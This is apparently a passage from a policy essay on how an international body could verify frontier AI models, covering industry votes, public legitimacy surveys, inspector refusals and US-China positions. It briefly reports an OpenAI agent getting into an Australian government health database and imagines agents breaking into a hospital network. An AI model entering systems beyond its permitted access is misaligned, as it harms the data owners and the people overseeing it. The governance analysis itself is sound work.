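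None of these plans would work internationally without large changes. Google hopes that other governments will automatically accept models its organisation has verified. Thomas would make foreign developers obey the rules without giving them a vote, partly because foreign nationals can't get the security clearances that some tests require. A French or Japanese regulator would then rely on tests written by an American board that includes American companies. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to resist this, and would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. Chinese developers would still be left out, and Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let them vote.

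### A commission of chief executives

The ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, co-chair it. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) lists 44 founding members. By my count, 27 of them come from companies or investment firms, eight from national governments and six from international organisations. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has a seat. The companies with seats include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Chinese company ZTE, and Accenture, which Anthropic pays to evaluate it.

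A week later, in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), more than 45 organisations and experts objected to the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation". The membership list includes the president of the Human Technology Foundation and the chair of the B Team, a non-profit group of business leaders, but no university, human rights group or consumer organisation. The signatories asked for independent members from civil society and academia, a regular way to contribute, and an explanation from the ITU of how the Commission fits with the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue.

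The Commission can't make rules. It meets once a year at the ITU's summit and issues "calls to action" on trust in AI, access to it and its uses, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission*. Executives are sensible members for much of this work. Unlike a professor, the heads of Vodafone, Orange and MTN can commit money and build networks to bring more people online.

This membership makes the Commission's work on trust harder to defend, because that work includes examining how much intervention responsible AI development needs. A panel with 27 business members can contribute to that question, but few people will see its answer as neutral. By August the Commission had announced on its website that new commissioners would join. At an online meeting reported in October, Kagame said that AI's benefits would compound "if we all have a voice" (KT Press' *Kagame Co-Chairs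 Global Commission Pushing for AI Benefits to Reach Everyone* (2026)), which is close to what his critics had asked for.

### Votes on tests and votes on findings

Developers have a reasonable claim to a vote on some test methods. Their engineers know which procedures are practical, and a company that has voted for a method will find it awkward to reject its results. The experience of ICH suggests that giving companies a vote can work when regulators adopt the final text and could have written one themselves.

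Self-interested voting is a problem because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose five of them are choosing between two tests of cyberattack ability. Three of their current models would need extra safeguards under the stricter test, but only one would under the looser test. Each developer can run both tests privately before the meeting, so the looser test could win by at least three votes to two without anybody mentioning a particular model. Drug companies debating the length of an animal study know much less about who will benefit, because the rule will apply to thousands of drugs not yet invented.

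I would let developers vote on how evaluators keep logs, contain a model and report uncertainty, when the choice doesn't decide who passes. They could comment on a pass mark, as observers can, but states or independent members should set it. Developers should have no part in writing or choosing secret test questions once the body's own staff can do this. Until then, the body will have to rely on outside evaluators and admit that early results are provisional.

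Votes on findings, however, create conflicts of interest. Hardly anyone would let a company vote on its own case, but letting its competitors vote is not much better. A competitor might gain customers if the company's new model were delayed by a month. It might also be lenient because its own model will be evaluated next.

FINRA lets people from the industry judge other firms. A disciplinary panel usually has a professional hearing officer and two members from the industry. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can find panellists who don't compete with the accused. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts, but in 2024 a federal appeals court still temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body with only five or ten frontier developers couldn't find industry panellists who don't compete with the accused.

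Thomas separates the staff who write the tests from those who enforce the rules, which is a good start. But he would let a developer appeal a finding to the whole board, which includes elected representatives of the developer's competitors. Those representatives should leave the room during such appeals. The developer could still take the case to an outside tribunal.

Engineers from other companies could still help as INPO's reviewers do, by visiting developers that want to improve their containment or monitoring and advising them privately. The body would keep this advice out of its findings to encourage companies to be frank. Visitors would still have to report any immediate danger they discovered, so some companies would show them less.

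## Acceptance by states and the public

A verification body needs both states and the public to accept its judgements. Even if it keeps a developer's rivals out of its appeals and reaches the right finding, it may achieve nothing if the developer's government ignores that finding. The same government can also keep inspectors out. Other states decide whether to act on a finding, for example by refusing to buy the product. Public trust matters mostly because governments find it easier to defy an inspectorate that their voters distrust.

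Advocates of including outsiders in international bodies often argue that it makes those bodies more acceptable to the public and to governments. Researchers have partly tested this claim on the public. For governments, the best evidence is how they have treated inspectors.

### What survey experiments have found

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of something and then ask everyone the same question. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the descriptions caused the difference.

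*Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) reports three such experiments on the UN climate talks. Bernauer and Gampfer recruited a large international sample through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, so the participants did not represent any country's population. *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer, 2013) summarises the results.

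In the first experiment, participants filled five places in their country's delegation. Most divided them about evenly between officials and outsiders. In the second, one group saw a delegation of officials only, and another saw one that also included an environmental campaigner, a scientist and a business representative. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings for how open, representative and effective they expected the talks to be. Participants somewhat distrusted the business representative but rated the campaigner, the scientist and the officials about the same.

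The third experiment produced much larger effects. Participants rated one delegation, learned that outsiders would leave or join it the following year, and rated it again. The ratings fell sharply when the outsiders were leaving and rose substantially when they were joining. People may care more about losing a voice than about having one. But participants who rate a delegation twice, with one change in between, can guess what the researchers are studying, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect. If the result is even roughly right, an AI body should be careful about admitting outsiders on terms it will later have to withdraw.

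Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, used better samples. In late 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people, chosen to represent the populations of Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most respondents read a one-sentence description of the UN or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group rated it without reading a description. All six kinds of description raised confidence.

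| Subject of the description | Average rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

Half a point is roughly the gap between the control group's confidence in the UN on security and its confidence in the IMF. None of the descriptions mentioned companies, campaigners or outside experts. The closest described public meetings, which a body can hold without giving outsiders any role. Efficiency also raised confidence about as much as openness did, so a body that admits outsiders and becomes much slower could lose the confidence it gained.

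Five of the six descriptions raised confidence in the IMF, two raised confidence in the UN's work on security, and none had a clear effect on confidence in its climate work. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may demand more of organisations with more power, or react more to news about organisations they know less well. If either explanation is right, the way an unfamiliar AI inspectorate worked would probably affect people's confidence in it.

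Researchers disagree about whether giving a body more power makes it less acceptable. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017) found that giving a global environmental body more authority did not, on average, change how legitimate people in Germany and the United States thought it was. In 2019, however, Germans and Americans rated invented organisations about 0.2 points lower on a nine-point scale when the organisations had extensive power over member states. This difference is small and should not deter governments from giving inspectors the powers they need.

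### Surveys about AI

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,000 Americans how much they trusted various institutions to manage AI. Trust was low to moderate for governments, companies and bodies that combine the two with other groups. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is mainly of historical interest.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) ran a much larger experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

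Respondents chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often if it put safety first. They also preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms, and international rules to national ones, but these gaps were only about a quarter as large. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted governments to write the rules, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents in five countries favoured international rules, but in the two countries with the leading developers, the Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

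The choice between governments and firms leaves out the arrangements most relevant here. A person who doesn't want OpenAI to write the rules might still want its engineers to explain a training run to an inspector. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about independent evaluators or an international body that employs them. So only one of these experiments separated business from other outsiders, and it concerned climate talks, not AI.

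A survey experiment could test fairly cheaply how industry experts' involvement affects public acceptance. Researchers could show people the same finding that a model is too dangerous to release, signed by officials alone, by officials and a university team, or by officials and engineers from a rival developer. They could also vary whether the model's developer was from the respondent's own country. Acceptance is most fragile when a body rules against people's own side, and those who approve of scientists in general may feel differently when scientists delay a product from a leading domestic company.

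Governments and civil-society groups may affect public opinion of an international body more than the body itself can. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020) reports an experiment on how almost 10,000 people in three countries viewed five international organisations. Statements by national governments and civil-society groups changed those views more than the organisations' own statements did. A civil-society group that has read the case files could therefore defend a finding more persuasively than the body's press office, but a hostile government could do a good deal of damage to the body's reputation.

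### A state's right to refuse an inspector

States protect themselves before inspectors make any findings by controlling who enters. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the OPCW sends each state the names, ranks and nationalities of its proposed inspectors. A state has 30 days after acknowledging the list to reject anyone on it in writing, and anyone it doesn't reject is considered accepted. It can object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General can take the problem to the Executive Council.

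The standard nuclear safeguards agreement similarly lets a state accept or refuse each inspector the IAEA proposes, and later ask the agency to withdraw one it had accepted. The agency's head can refer repeated refusals to its Board of Governors.

States have understandable reasons to want the right to refuse particular experts. Some inspectors whom governments lent to UNSCOM reported to those governments, and Ukraine objected to a Russian nominee to the UN's AI panel because of his links to the Russian state. A government that can refuse the person it most distrusts is more likely to accept the others.

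Rules on nationality offer further protection. Under the chemical weapons treaty, no citizen of the accusing or accused state may join a challenge inspection team. The OPCW and the IAEA must also recruit from a wide range of countries, though competence comes first.

An inspected state can also block an AI evaluator without formally refusing her. If she needs the state's security clearance to see a classified test, the state can leave her application unanswered for a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits similar delays with visas by setting a deadline for states to issue them. An AI treaty could set a deadline for clearances too, or let the international body vet its own staff to an agreed standard.

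### How Iran used the right

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors who specialised in uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He called the step disproportionate but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" it.

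Iran's foreign ministry called its barring of inspectors retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain (Al-Monitor, *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion*, 2023). A diplomat in Vienna said that Iran had rejected every French and German member of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons (Dawn, *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors*, 2023). If so, the inspectors lost access because of their governments' actions, regardless of their own conduct. In November, Grossi still called the loss a "very serious blow" to the agency's work (Reuters, *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says*, 2023).

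The agency could still inspect Iran's plants with other inspectors, but Iran had made the inspections less expert without openly breaking the agreement. France, Germany, Britain and the United States all have enrichment plants, which is probably one reason so many enrichment experts come from those countries. Rejecting a few nationalities can therefore remove a large share of the experts in a narrow field.

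An AI body would be even more vulnerable to states rejecting experts by nationality. Suppose it has 30 people who can test a model for cyberattack capability, and 20 of them are American or British. If a state rejects both nationalities, ten remain, and some of those will be busy or have worked for the developer.

The body could let each state refuse two inspectors a year without giving a reason, much as lawyers in American courts can dismiss a few jurors. For any further refusal, the state would have to give a reason, which a panel from other states would review. The state would also have to accept a replacement who had passed the same proficiency test. A government could still break these limits, but it could no longer claim to be following the rules when it did.

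### Where the evaluators are

Most of the specialist evaluators who have worked with frontier developers are in the United States or Britain. METR is in Berkeley, Transluce in San Francisco, SecureBio in Massachusetts and Apollo Research in London. This list covers only prominent organisations and leaves out Chinese institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also tests models for serious risks. The concentration in two countries is not surprising, since evaluators need access to developers and many used to work for one.

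The concentration of AI evaluation follows that of AI itself. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Security Council in September 2025 that a handful of companies and countries dominated progress in AI, according to Global Issues' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025). A year later, the leaders who called for control of frontier models wanted countries in every region to have access to "trusted evaluation capabilities", Hindustan Times reported. The Network of national institutes falls short of this, with one African member and none from Latin America.

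A government without its own evaluators has to take a finding on trust. If a Californian team reports that a Californian company's model is safe to sell in Brazil, Brazilian officials can check the team's funding and read its report, but they need someone who could have run the test themselves to judge whether it was sound.

Regional laboratories would give them such people. A laboratory in São Paulo or Nairobi could repeat part of a test and would be better placed to check safeguards in local languages. The main drawback is that models would be harder to keep secret. If each site that holds a copy of a model has a 1% chance of having it stolen each year, six independent sites have nearly a 6% chance of at least one theft. The laboratories could instead test the model remotely on the developer's machines, but the developer might then see their questions.

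Paired teams would include the second country in the original test. Brazil and Argentina have a similar arrangement for nuclear sites. Since the early 1990s, their joint agency has sent Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, alongside the IAEA. Each country has its own plants to protect while it inspects the other's, which gives both a reason to behave well. Adding a Kenyan evaluator to a team at OpenAI would not create this balance, because Kenya has no frontier developer for Americans to inspect.

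Pairing also takes time. A team with ten working days before a release loses nearly a third of its testing time if it spends three of them getting the second evaluator cleared and familiar with the tools. The body could reduce this delay by clearing and training pairs in advance. It should also require both members to sign the report or record a dissent. Otherwise, a developer's home team could do the work while the foreign partner only made it look international.

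Training posts deal with the shortage itself, but slowly. The IAEA has long run a safeguards traineeship, lasting most of a year, for young professionals from developing countries. An AI trainee might need about as long to be able to lead part of a test, and a senior evaluator who spent one day a week training someone would lose a fifth of their testing time. Many trainees would then get offers from developers in California. Guaranteed jobs at regional laboratories would keep some of them, though probably not those developers most wanted.

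I would start with the trainees and remote laboratories, because they need little access to secrets. Pairs could follow once enough people have passed the same proficiency test. But none of this will help much if the governments of the leading developers refuse to take part.

### The American and Chinese positions

France convened the Security Council on 23 September 2026 to discuss the risks of frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to get knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government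 database of health statistics.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had told the Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In New Delhi in 2026, he argued that bureaucracies and centralised control would hinder a brighter future with AI, Common Dreams reported.

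Taken at face value, this is an objection to a central authority, and the September 2026 version allows for talks between governments. The objection would rule out a UN inspectorate with power over American companies, but not necessarily a reciprocal agreement with one other country. American inspectors counted Soviet and then Russian missiles for decades under such agreements.

The Center on International Cooperation describes China's position at the meeting as the opposite of America's. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also stresses national sovereignty and equal rights to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters.

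China can support an institution without agreeing to admit its inspectors. A body that shared technology with developing countries and left each state to supervise its own companies would give China most of what it has asked for. The United States could therefore resist intrusive verification by opposing the body, while China could do so by joining a weak one.

The American and Chinese answers in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment give no sign that public opinion is forcing either government's hand.

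Two days after the Council met, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. The announcement followed a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries planned another exchange by November.

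An incident channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital network, American officials could quickly explain that it was not a government attack. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe them without being able to examine the agents' logs. Unless the November exchange went far beyond what the two sides announced in September, neither country can check what the other's developers are doing.

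### Whether private evaluators could cross the divide

States have occasionally admitted private scientists to places that foreign officials could not visit. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The two governments had argued for years about whether a ban on testing could be verified. American seismologists were working there within weeks, while the Soviet Union had suspended its tests. When it resumed them in 1987, it made the scientists switch off the sensors during each explosion. The project showed that foreigners could work near a secret site, but the host government still controlled what they could measure.

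An American evaluator at a Chinese developer would face similar limits, as well as suspicion. Chinese officials would notice that many American evaluators used to work for American developers, and that Anthropic employees help to fund Transluce. They might expect a report on a Chinese model's weaknesses to reach the American government, because American courts can order organisations to hand over information in secret. Foreign investigators also have reason to be nervous in China. In 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that runs background checks on businesses, and detained five local employees.

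American officials would suspect a Chinese evaluator of copying a model or its training methods. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, so the evaluator's promise of confidentiality would carry little weight, even if it were sincere. Many Chinese institutions that test models also have state backing. An exchange of "private" evaluators might therefore pair an American non-profit with a Chinese state laboratory, and each side would see the other's team as less independent than its own.

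Auditing provides a more encouraging precedent. For years China kept American inspectors away from the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Under a 2020 US law, those companies faced removal from American stock exchanges if China kept refusing access. In 2022 China let in the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit regulator that Congress created. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, chose which audits to examine, and found serious deficiencies. China gave way because well over a hundred companies stood to lose their American listings. The inspectors' status as employees of a non-profit probably mattered much less.

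AI evaluators are not backed by any such threat, so they would do better to begin with work that needs no entry permit. Several Chinese developers publish their trained models, which anyone can download. An American and a Chinese team could test the same published model separately, exchange transcripts and try to explain any differences. They could do the final comparison in Singapore, whose institute has already helped lead joint tests with other countries.

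However, this would expose Chinese models much more than American ones, because the leading American developers keep their best models on their own servers and block most users in China. China would have little reason to continue unless at least one of those developers let the Chinese team test a comparable model through a monitored connection. The company would need the American government's consent.
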